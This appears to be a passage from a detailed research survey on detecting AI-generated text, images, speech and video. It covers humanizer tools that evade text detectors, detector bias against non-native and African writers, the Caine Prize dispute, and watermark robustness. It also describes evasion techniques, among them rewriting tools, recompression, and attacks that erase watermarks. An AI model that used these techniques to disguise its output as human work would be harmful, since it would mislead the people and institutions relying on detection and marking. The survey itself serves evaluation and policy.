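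The scientific subject matter may have contributed. The 2025 audit included no scientific writing, and Epoch AI found that detectors missed imitations of an author most often in that kind of writing. Still, the tool is the most likely explanation. Karr and colleagues also ran the original human abstracts through it. For the recent papers, Pangram flagged 3.3% of the rewritten human abstracts and 3.4% of the rewritten machine ones. Who had written the original text made almost no difference, because Pangram didn't detect the tool's style.

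That advantage may not last. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analyzed a public comparison from October 2026 in which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 commercial rewriting tools. On average, the detectors gave the output of the tool from the August abstracts study a 13% probability of being human, the lowest of the 11. The tool that Pangram had handled easily in 2025 averaged 60%, and the highest average for any tool was 96%.

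These figures are average scores, not miss rates, and the texts were essays, emails, blog posts and similar writing. They show that a result for one tool and one set of detectors can't support a general claim that rewriting does or doesn't defeat detection, but they don't prove that detectors had learned to recognize the tool from the August study.

### What the tools do to the facts

Text that evades a detector is less useful if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues checked whether 11 rewriting tools preserved numbers, names and quoted passages. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. No tool kept more than 4 of the 15 quoted passages word for word.

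Many of those passages were sample phrases or terms, so rewording them didn't necessarily make the text false. The tools altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of the documents. Each figure is based on about 20 documents. A program checked for changes, and other AI systems validated its checks.

Some changes are more serious than a wrong number. In one rewritten passage from Jabarian and Imas, the tool added a 2017 Mayo Clinic recommendation that was not in the original. In another, it attributed a bill's defeat to a court loss, when the bill had been voted down.

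Wang and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how well a tool evades detection and how much it distorts the content. Tools that evaded detectors better tended to keep fewer details, but the correlation of −0.46 was too uncertain to rule out chance, and the tool with the lowest evasion score still altered 55% of the documents. The relationship matters because careful writers would have little use for tools that could evade detection only by distorting the content.

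### Two labels for the same edited text

The cases so far involve text that a machine wrote and a tool then disguised. When a person writes the text and a model improves it, people disagree about whether a detector should label it as AI output.

One of the versions in the August study was of this kind. Gemini reworded a human abstract without access to the article. It had instructions to make the prose sound better, so it did more than correct the grammar. Karr and colleagues report the results under two labels:

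| Detector and period | Flagged | Miss rate if the text counts as AI | Wrong-flag rate if it counts as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 2013–2015 | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| GPTZero, 2013–2015 | 38% | 62% | 38% |
| Pangram, 2023–2025 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| GPTZero, 2023–2025 | 49% | 52% | 49% |

Pangram is the better detector if reworded text counts as AI, and GPTZero is better if it counts as human, even though the scores are the same in both cases. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 untouched abstracts from 2013–2015. Much of their disagreement may therefore come from how much editing each one treats as machine writing. Both offer categories for partly edited text, which are lost when scores are split at a single threshold of 0.5.

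Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the untouched recent abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Neither flagged any of the untouched older ones, so most of the researchers whose recent abstracts were flagged had probably used AI. That may also be why both detectors flagged more of the reworded recent abstracts than of the reworded older ones.

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. That is a fair warning to universities that allow AI editing but treat any flag as misconduct. They caution against treating the two rates as errors of the same kind, and their finding doesn't show that the detectors contradict themselves. The high flag rate on edited abstracts is an error only if edited text counts as human, and the high miss rate after rewriting is one only if text with machine-chosen wording counts as AI.

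Researchers also apply opposite labels to reworded human text without comparing the labels. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts in Shill and Nandi's test and 15% of the human texts that a model had rewritten in Perrone and Romano's. Shill and Nandi count the flagged texts as false accusations, while Perrone and Romano count the other 85% as misses, so similar flag rates become error rates of 14% and 85%.

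### How much editing, and what kind

Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark...*, studied what happens between the two extremes. They took 15,722 human documents and had language models edit them in eight steps, until a model had edited every sentence. The kind of edit changed from step to step. This is how often Fast-DetectGPT flagged the documents at four stages:

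| Sentences edited by AI | Latest edit | Essays | Government reports | News | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 16% | 42% | 48% | 18% |
| 15% | polished | 20% | 44% | 49% | 16% |
| 50% | shortened | 8% | 19% | 22% | 6% |
| 100% | polished | 12% | 19% | 24% | 12% |

In all four kinds of writing, this detector flagged fully edited documents less often than unedited human ones. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when two 2026 models reworded government texts in an exaggerated AI style. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC in that test was 0.39, worse than guessing. Detectors that rely on predictability seem unsuited to edited human text.

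Other detectors had different patterns, but many did worst around the halfway stage, partly because of the kind of edit made there. When Bsharat and colleagues kept the share of edited sentences fixed, shortened text was generally harder to detect than expanded text, probably because a model adds its own words when it expands a sentence but mostly removes the writer's when it shortens one. The researchers tested no commercial detectors, so it is unclear how strongly this affects Pangram or GPTZero.

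The benchmark labels a document as AI if a model edited even one sentence. A detector that flags a document exactly when a model has edited at least half of its sentences would flag five of the eight edited versions. It would miss 37.5% of them under the benchmark's label, but it would make no mistakes if the label used the same threshold as the detector.

### What a forecast should count as success

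Sadasivan and colleagues suggested that a detector used in plagiarism cases should catch more than 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging less than 1% of human text. That standard is a reasonable starting point for AI text that a tool has rewritten. The detector should meet it against every widely used rewriting tool, since people who want to avoid detection will choose whichever tool works. The human texts in the test should include texts edited with AI in the ways the institution allows. Testers should count rewrites that garble the facts separately, because those may fail for reasons other than detection.

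A forecast also has to specify when the test takes place, because a detector may catch a tool's output only after an update. In the August study, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero failed this standard for at least one popular tool when judging single abstracts. No one has tested whether newer detectors can meet it against all such tools, even after an update.

For mixed text, "Did AI write this?" is a poor test of any detector, because the answer depends on the rule chosen for what counts as AI-written. Forecasters could instead predict whether a detector will be able to estimate the share of wording that came from a model to within, say, ten percentage points. Researchers could check the estimates against writing sessions like those that Dycke and colleagues logged word by word. A university or publisher could then set its own limit, though the share of machine wording wouldn't show whose ideas the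 text contains.

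## Which human writers are wrongly flagged

Flagging an essay written without AI is always an error, while flagging an AI-edited essay may or may not be, depending on what counts as AI writing. An average false-positive rate can hide differences between groups of writers. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of all essays might flag 1% of each group's essays, or it might flag 10% of the essays by one-tenth of students and none by the rest.

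### The 2023 test of non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven popular detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

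Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest. Someone with a limited English vocabulary more often picks the expected word, which a statistical detector counts as a sign of machine writing.

To check this explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell sharply, to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their flag rate rose to 56.7%. The second result is harder to interpret, because the detectors may have picked up some of ChatGPT's own wording. In the first experiment, any such effect would have raised the flag rate.

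The gap between the two groups has possible causes besides language. The TOEFL essays were written in answer to exam questions, and many candidates prepare for these by practicing set formulas. Liang and colleagues note that their samples were small and that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2. They also found lower perplexity in conference abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries, but an author's country is only a rough guide to their first language.

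People still cite the 91 essays as evidence about current detectors. HEPI's August 2026 article on fairness opens with them.

### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Isley and colleagues provide a much larger and more recent test. They ran 2025–26 versions of GPTZero and Pangram on applications from 2020 to 2022, when practically no applicant could have used a chatbot. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. The ranges below cover the three years:

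| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS, another English test. That rules out a disparity like the one in 2023, but not a small one. Only 1,580 applicants reported language scores across all six years. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, Pangram's average rate of 0.3% would produce two or three wrong flags among them. With so few, the study could easily miss a rate twice that of other applicants.

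The wrong flags mostly didn't fall on the same applicants repeatedly, as they would if some people naturally wrote like a machine. In 2020, Pangram labeled 1.4% of essays "AI" or "mixed", and 6.3% of applicants received at least one of these labels. If the labels had fallen on essays at random, the share would have been 6.8%. This suggests that something about the individual essay, such as its topic, matters more than the writer's general style. For example, leaving out the answers to one of the five questions lowered the share of 2022 applicants with a high-confidence GPTZero flag from 1.4% to 0.8%.

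All four rates were highest in 2022. The deadline that year came one day after ChatGPT's release, but writing tools built on earlier models already existed, so a few of the flags may have been correct.

Formatting can affect the result too. Isley and colleagues removed file headers and the text of the essay questions before running the detectors. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to another label. Nobody knows how many of those essays were human-written. Still, a university that uploads raw files may get flags that depend more on its own question than on the student's answer.

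### Genre, length, language and disability

Older and simpler detectors tend to wrongly flag formal prose. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged news stories and government reports far more often than essays. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, the classifier trained on GPT-2 text did worst on news articles, while Pangram's false-positive rate stayed below 1% in every genre.

The best detectors seem to rarely mistake professional writing for AI output. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages that established authors wrote themselves.

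Short human-written texts are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Pangram's own figures, reproduced in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026), show a false-positive rate of about 0.02% for texts of 50 to 99 words. That is low, but about five times Pangram's overall rate.

The evidence is weaker for languages other than English. The near-zero false-positive rates that Desai and colleagues found cover only English documents. Detectors missed a lot of non-English machine text in Visokay and colleagues' tests, but they may still wrongly flag human writing in those languages.

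Pangram reports that version 4 flagged none of the 25,996 American school essays in PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection. The collection includes subgroups by ethnicity, disability status and whether the student was still learning English. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) finds this result suspicious because perfect scores often point to a flaw in the test, such as test data leaking into the training data.

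At Pangram's reported rate of 0.0041%, a detector would wrongly flag about one essay in that collection on average, and none about a third of the time, so a score of zero is not surprising in itself. A more serious concern is that Pangram may have trained on these essays, since a public set of student essays is an obvious place for its developers to look for wrongly flagged texts.

The PERSUADE result is weak evidence about neurodivergent writers. Disability status covers many conditions that don't affect writing, so a zero for the whole group shows little about autistic or dyslexic students.

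### The dispute over African writers

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for the short story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had classified all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem.

Kundizeza denied using AI, Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*. He said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil and had gone through standard editing. He also rejected the suggestion that differences from his earlier work cast doubt on the story, saying a writer can change and improve over five years.

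The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, criticized the magazine for publishing without a human investigation to back up the score, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). Vara cited Pangram's internal research, which showed that its assessments were rarely wrong.

The Caine Prize opened its own review and reported the outcome in a statement on its *Press* page. Reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analyzed the metadata of his drafts, four successive Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the trustees confirmed the award on November 11.

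Several other Black authors faced accusations of AI use that year, and critics on social media said that people were directing such accusations mainly at non-white writers. This may be because detectors wrongly flag African writers more often, or because people are quicker to check and accuse them. Even a detector with the same error rate for everyone would lead to unequal accusations if people used it mostly on Black prizewinners, and testing the detector can't show whether they do.

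The Pan-African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* (2026) argues that detectors penalize careful English. Whitcomb attributes this argument to Timi Olagunju. Schools in former British colonies taught generations of students to write formally and correctly, and the article warns that institutions may now treat those qualities as signs of AI writing. It calls for inquiries that examine drafts and document histories, and opposes penalties based on a detector score alone.

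But schooled English doesn't necessarily look more machine-like. The article mentions Nigerian writers who use "kindly" where Americans would write "please". A less common word is harder for a model to predict, so it would make a statistical detector less likely to flag the text. Standard essay structures would have the opposite effect, and only a test can show which effect is larger.

Whitcomb describes such a test by the blogger Cremieux. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the Pan-African Review published before 2024. The share of articles it flagged rose in 2024 and then much more steeply in 2025 and 2026. If careful African English set off the detector, Pangram should have flagged older articles too.

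Pangram could have trained on those older articles and learned to label them human. Its chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that the company had not trained on them, but outsiders cannot verify this. Whitcomb avoided the problem by testing two of his own unpublished novels from before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged neither, but they represent only one writer's style. The admissions essays are better evidence because they come from confidential files and about half of the applicants had studied outside the United States.

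Whitcomb also reports that Pangram classifies the article about careful English as AI-generated. That result doesn't support either side, because people who trust Pangram will conclude that a machine wrote the article, and people who think Pangram penalizes careful English will count another false positive.

Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, argues that no research shows racial bias in the best current detectors. He reports that Pangram classified two stories Kundizeza wrote before ChatGPT as fully human. This suggests that Kundizeza's earlier style didn't trigger the detector, but two stories are very little evidence of how it treats his later work.

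The 2023 study by Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors, including GPTZero. Chakrabarty mistakenly says that neither Pangram nor GPTZero existed in 2023, and dismisses the study's findings as outdated for that reason. GPTZero's low error rates on the admissions essays are a stronger argument that the findings no longer apply.

### Suspicion without a detector

Readers can make the same accusation without detection software. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me* (Olang', 2025), Olang' describes sending off a proposal that had taken days of work and being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. Olang' agrees that the two styles share features such as balanced sentences and frequent transitions, and points out that many Kenyans had to learn English formally.

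Human readers are worse than the best detectors at identifying AI text. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-generated. The officers' AUROC was 0.70. In about a third of the cases where they leaned toward AI, GPTZero had not classified the essay as AI-generated. They also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-generated, and this gap remained after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and GPTZero's classification. Honest writers could be worse off if an institution stopped using detectors but still penalized suspected AI use.

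### What a test without wrong flags can prove

When a detector flags none of n human texts, its true false-positive rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p and the texts are independent, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Human texts, none flagged by Pangram | Number | Highest compatible false-positive rate |
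|---|---|---|
| Pan-African Review articles from before 2024 | 150 | 2.0% |
| Epoch AI's passages by established authors | 495 | 0.6% |
| PERSUADE school essays | 25,996 | 0.012% |

The 150 articles are enough to rule out a large bias but not a small one. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such articles would flag none of the 150 only about once in 2,200 tests. One that wrongly flagged 1% would flag none of them 22% of the time.

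The test therefore can't show that African writers face a rate as low as the 0.0041% that Pangram reports overall. The upper limit of 2% is nearly 500 times as high. Lowering it to 0.0041% would require about 73,000 texts that African writers are known to have written without AI, none of them flagged.

Texts by the same person may not be independent. Epoch AI used five passages by each author. If a detector always flagged either all of an author's passages or none of them, the 495 passages would count as only 99 independent ones, and the upper limit on the rate of wrongly flagged texts would be 3%. The scattered flags in the admissions data suggest that the real limit is closer to 0.6%.

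The texts also have to resemble the one in dispute. A detector's results on magazine articles about politics and society are only indirect evidence of how it treats literary fiction.

### From an error rate to a single case

Bender argues that you can't tell from a claim of high accuracy what a detector's output means for a particular text. Accuracy is an average over a test collection, and it depends on how much of that collection is machine-written. Even a false-positive rate is an average over many writers, so it may not apply to someone if the collection contains little writing like theirs.

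How far a flag can be trusted depends heavily on that rate, which is uncertain. Suppose machines wrote one in ten of the stories submitted to a prize. If Pangram's reported error rates hold for these stories, about one flag in 2,700 is wrong. If the false-positive rate for such writers is instead 2%, the upper limit from the 150 articles, about 15% of the flags are wrong. Evidence such as drafts, dated files and correspondence can then greatly raise or lower the odds that a particular author was wrongly flagged.

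The chance of wrongly flagging someone also rises with the number of people checked. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 honest prizewinners. At Pangram's reported rate, the chance would be 0.4%.

Bender also objects that some of Pangram's published case studies report only the false positives and others only the misses. Either number can mislead on its own, since a program that called every text human would have no false positives. But the two case studies Bender cites both used Pangram 4, which caught 998 of 1,000 texts by a Gemini model in one and flagged no student essays in the other. A program that gave every text the same label would do badly on one of them. Bender's objection to another Pangram article is stronger, because the company states in the headline that AI is writing prize-winning fiction and supports this only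 with its own scores.

### Whether the disparity is built into detection

Any detector that relies on perplexity alone is biased against predictable writers. Perplexity depends only on how likely a model is to write the text, while the ideal score, m(x)/h(x), also depends on how likely a person is to write it. Suppose a model is ten times as likely to write a plain sentence as a fancier one, and so is a person. The plain sentence has lower perplexity, but the ratio is the same for both sentences, so the plain wording is not evidence that a machine wrote it.

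A classifier trained on enough human and machine text can learn something close to that ratio. It can learn that language learners also write simple, predictable sentences, and rely instead on habits specific to AI assistants. Training alone doesn't guarantee this. The classifier trained on GPT-2 text did badly on human writing, and Liang and colleagues' seven detectors included trained ones. The low rates on the admissions essays suggest that most of the 2023 disparity came from weak detectors and can be avoided.

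Bias can still return when developers have too little writing from a group. A classifier estimates h(x) from its training examples. If those include very little formal Nigerian prose, it may underestimate how likely a person is to write that way, making the ratio too high. Developers can fix this by collecting more of that writing from before ChatGPT. More data won't help people whose writing is almost indistinguishable from a model's, because Garland's inequality then implies that any detector must either flag honest work or miss machine text.

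The choice of threshold determines how much harm a remaining difference does. Imagine two groups of honest writers whose detector scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the second group's curve shifted half a standard deviation toward the machine side. The same threshold then produces different false-positive rates:

| First group | Second group | Extra wrong flags per 10,000 essays in the second group |
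|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 38 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 240 |
| 5% | 12.6% | 760 |

At the strictest threshold, the second group's rate of wrong flags is more than six times the first group's, but both rates are low. As the threshold loosens, the ratio shrinks while the number of extra wrong flags grows quickly. A disparity too small to notice at today's strict settings could therefore become serious if institutions loosened their thresholds to catch newer models.

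Among the admissions essays, counting Pangram's "mixed" label as a flag raised the share flagged in 2025 from 23.2% to 34.5%. If applicants wrote roughly two-thirds of the 2025 essays without AI and the earlier error rates still applied, one to two of the 11 added percentage points would be wrong flags. The share of honest applicants with at least one wrong flag would rise from under 1% to between 6% and 12%.

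Looser thresholds may not even catch text from the new models. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, a looser threshold still missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Retraining on the new model's text worked far better and didn't raise the false-positive rate.

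## Images, audio and video

Under good conditions, the best image detectors do about as well as the best text detectors. But images, audio and video usually lose detail when people share them, including some of the evidence detectors need.

The NTIRE 2026 challenge, held with the computer vision conference CVPR, measured that loss for images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 108,750 real images from the web and 185,750 images from 42 generators. The organizers wrote prompts from captions of the real images and matched the two groups in size and compression, so that detectors couldn't rely on subject or file format. The official training set covered 20 open generators. Most of the best open models, and the commercial ones, appeared only in later stages. The organizers applied one to five random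 distortions, such as blur, noise or compression, to half of the test images.

| Team | AUROC, undistorted images | AUROC, distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| MICV (first) | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ant International (second) | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard (third) | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| Shallow Real (ninth) | 0.995 | 0.834 |

The ninth-placed team nearly matched the winner on undistorted images but fell far behind on distorted ones. The winner did only slightly worse on distorted images, but even that small drop matters when few false positives are allowed. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would detect about 95% of undistorted AI images at a 1% false-positive rate, but only about 65% of distorted ones.

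The winner had trained on millions of images, including some from commercial generators such as GPT-Image, so its result is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar generators. The runner-up's result is more encouraging because that team made its extra training images with open generators only, although the public datasets it added may have contained images from other generators.

### What detectors look for, and how sharing removes it

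Many image generators enlarge a coarse internal version of the picture, which can leave faint repeating patterns. Some pixels on a camera's sensor are slightly more sensitive than others, which leaves a noise pattern in photographs that generated images lack. In speech, detectors look for flaws from the step that produces the sound wave, and for odd rhythm or breathing. Video detectors also compare frames to find objects or lighting that change in impossible ways. The leading NTIRE teams retrained large vision models on real and generated images and let the models learn whatever separated the two, rather than programming in any of these clues.

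Many of these traces are in the finest detail, which platforms discard. According to *TrueFake* (2025), Facebook shrinks images wider than 720 pixels to that width, and X does the same at 1,200. A square image 2,048 pixels wide has 4.2 million pixels, and Facebook's version has about 520,000, so each remaining pixel blends about eight of the originals. This erases patterns that repeated every two or three pixels. Compression then removes more fine detail. Similarly, an old-fashioned phone line cuts everything in a voice below 300 and above 3,400 hertz.

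A platform processes every upload in the same way, whether real or generated, so processing can't increase the total variation distance between the two. The same is true when one program paraphrases both human and machine text. Retraining can help a detector make better use of the traces that remain, but it can't recover those that processing removed. Copying text avoids this problem because it leaves every word intact.

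### Images that circulated online

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that people had shared online, most of them tied to news events or claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence that AI was used in each of the 600 images, such as a creator's admission or a published investigation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images that a detector catches and the share of real photographs that it accepts. Guessing scores 50%.

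Ten specialized image detectors scored between 50% and 67%. One that had averaged 95% on eight earlier benchmarks scored 61% here. General models did better, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 79%. It caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs.

Some of the general models' success came from what surrounded the picture. For 126 of the AI images, the researchers had both the original post and a crop showing only the picture. Cropping lowered the general models' average detection rate by 12.8 percentage points, and by 45 points where it removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a picture of a train because of the visible mark from the video generator Sora, then accepted the same picture without the mark.

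Small edits were even harder to detect. For 17 of 20 edited photographs, most of the 24 detectors and models classified both the edited version and the original as real. None could distinguish a real photograph of a storefront from a copy in which AI had removed two parked vehicles. Someone had submitted the copy as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared.

This test probably understates what the best detectors can do, because it included no commercial products and left out the NTIRE winner, although two of the researchers had been on the winning team. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools on 232 political images from social media. Reality Defender classified about 93.5% of them correctly, but a program that called every image fake would have scored 86%, because 200 of them were fake. The published rates imply that Reality Defender missed 11 fakes and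 wrongly flagged 4 of the 32 real images. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 images chosen to be difficult, also found that commercial detectors typically beat general models and open detectors.

### Generators newer than the detector

Image detectors go out of date as text detectors do. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used Community Notes, the system in which users of X add corrections to posts, to find 10,866 AI images from 2023 to 2025. They added as many real images and ran existing detectors and general models on all of them without retraining:

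| Detector | Detection rate, early 2023 | Detection rate, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 75% | 39% |
| B-Free | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general model) | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general model) | 61% | 46% |

False-positive rates were already between 21% and 31% and hardly changed over the period, so the decline came from the AI images. Some of the decline may be an artifact, since the general models could have seen the older images in training. In a manual check, about 9% of the AI labels were also wrong.

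Retraining detectors on newer images restores much of their lost accuracy, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to other image collections. *AIGI-26* (2026) tested 15 existing detectors on images from 26 modern generators, and most performed near chance. A detector trained on such images had an average precision of 83.5% to 99.9%, depending on the generator. Average precision measures how well a detector's scores rank AI images above real ones, so the new images evidently still contained many traces of their origin. But six older designs retrained on the same collection were only 53% to 66% accurate on a different one.

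A better design can also reduce the need to retrain. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes a detector with an average AUROC of 0.961 across 33 generators. It averaged 0.934 on the 14 newest, all released after the images the researchers used to select the final version. Four rival designs trained on the same data scored between 0.825 and 0.888 on those 14.

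### Speech

The highest accuracy in any of these media comes from a speech test run by the company Podonos. The test has 4,524 English clips averaging just under five seconds. Half are real recordings, and the rest come from about 25 speech generators, including current voice-cloning systems. Podonos keeps the labels secret. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report the October results, in which 13 of 28 detectors were at least 95% accurate. Their company's two detectors each made three errors, for an accuracy of 99.93%. In May the best detector scored 98.05%.

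Detectors that anyone can download did much worse. Nine of the 11 scored between 48% and 63%, and many of those were trained on output from speech generators that date from 2018 or earlier. Commercial products varied widely too. Reality Defender, the most accurate tool on the political images, flagged 54% of the real speech as AI-generated.

It is unclear how well the leading detectors would do outside this test. The real clips come from three public collections of read speech that developers often use for training, so a detector could score well partly by recognizing those collections. Podonos also made versions that imitate phone calls but had published no results for them by the end of October. Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025) found in *TwinShift* that detectors performed poorly when both the generator and the speaker were new to them.

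The last large test on circulating audio, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), covers fakes that people encountered online in 2024. The AUROC of leading open detectors was 48% lower on its audio than on earlier benchmarks, and the drops for images and video were similar. Poor tuning was part of the problem. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one simple open detector's accuracy on this benchmark by 18 points to 81%, close to the best commercial detector's 82%.

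### Video

Video has the weakest results. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the first frame and a description of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. The generators produced 16,056 fake continuations.

Seven conventional detectors that had scored AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on older tests averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on this one, depending on the generator. At a 5% false-positive rate they caught 3% to 8% of the fakes, about what random flagging would achieve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model in the test, reached a balanced accuracy of 63%. A specialized detector called Skyra scored around 75%, but this fell to about 55% when the researchers replaced the timestamps in its prompt with frame numbers, so it had relied on the timing of the frames more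 than on the picture.

Fake videos were harder to detect when the generator started from a real frame. For one generator, specially trained models detected on average 70.5% of the videos made from text alone, 42.7% of those made from text and a real first frame, and 28.3% of those made from text and real first and last frames.

The researchers then imitated what happens to a video as people share it by recompressing the clips, halving their width and height, cutting the frame rate to eight frames per second and adding a news badge. The specially trained models' average detection rate fell from 46% to 30% after recompression alone, to 8% after halving the width and height as well, and to 1.4% after all four changes.

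These clips were made for a study, but results were also poor on videos circulating online. Lin and colleagues ran three commercial tools on 173 political videos, and all three were less accurate than a program that labeled every video fake. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.85 on the videos, compared with 0.97 on the images, and may have drawn on news reports about the same fakes.

### What people can tell unaided

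| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| Difficult AI images and photographs | 54% correct |
| A more varied set of images | 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs correct |
| Speech | 73% correct in two large studies |
| Clones of particular voices | about 60% correctly identified as AI |
| Video clips of crises | 60% of fakes and 72% of real clips correct |

The 54% figure comes from *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), in which 165 people judged Midjourney images chosen to be hard to identify. The images in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) ranged from obvious fakes that nearly everyone caught to ones that two in three people took for real. People's measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on which images researchers choose.

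*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) summarizes the speech studies, including one in which listeners judged a voice clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts many other results between 60% and 80%.

In the crisis video clips, people recognized only 41% of the fakes made by Seedance 2.0 and mistook 23% of the real clips for generated ones. Five reviewers in a row accepted each of 633 fakes as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly better than chance on those.

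### Why watermarks have more room

The brightness of a pixel, unlike a word, can be changed by half a percent. A simple image watermark adds 1 to some color values and subtracts 1 from the others, in a pattern set by a secret key. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, so nobody would notice the change. The detector then checks whether the values correlate with the pattern.

An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million color values. Suppose that the picture's own detail, after the detector has filtered out what it can predict, varies by about 10 units. If the values are independent, the score is

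z = 1 × √3,000,000 / 10 ≈ 173

A 200-token text in which 60% of the tokens are favored has a z-score of 2.8. If compression wiped out 95% of the image pattern, the image's z-score would still be almost 9. Real pixels aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the margin is large. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second provides 160,000 values, and every frame of a video provides as many as an image. Cropping and rotation cause a different problem, because the detector has to realign the pattern before testing for it.

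Besides OpenAI's statement about screenshots, there is a little evidence that image watermarks survive ordinary sharing. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, fact-checkers reported an invisible watermark in a picture of a hospital arrival that had circulated on social media. One case isn't enough to estimate how often watermarks survive, and the speech and video tests above didn't include invisible watermarks.

The NTIRE organizers included deliberate watermark-erasing attacks among their distortions, so tools for removing watermarks already exist. The theorem about removing text watermarks also applies to images, since an attacker can have another model repeatedly redraw an image with slight changes. Open generators leave the same gap in watermarking for images as they do for text.

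### Which medium is likely to go first

Photographs in which AI has changed only a small area and short, low-resolution AI videos will probably be the first to become undetectable without an identifying mark. Images made entirely by AI are likely to stay detectable longer, and clean recordings of AI speech longer still.

The judgement about video is tentative. Liang, Ma and colleagues tested no commercial detectors and didn't retrain any detectors on the nine generators. Old image and speech detectors also score near chance on new generators, while newly trained ones do well, so the video detectors may have failed only because they were out of date. A video also contains far more data than an image, which leaves more places for traces to survive. The judgement would be much firmer if a detector trained on current generators still failed on recompressed clips.

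The prediction for small edits is better supported, because most of an edited photograph is real and even a retrained detector would have little generated content to examine. Speech is the hardest to judge. Its detectors have the best scores, but almost all of the recent evidence comes from clean recordings, and fraudulent phone calls are much harder to detect.

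## What lasting or failing detection would mean for marking laws and oversight

European law now requires marks on AI-generated text as well as on images, audio and video, although text has the least room for a watermark. The effectiveness of such a law depends partly on whether anyone can still recognize unmarked AI-generated content.

### What European law requires

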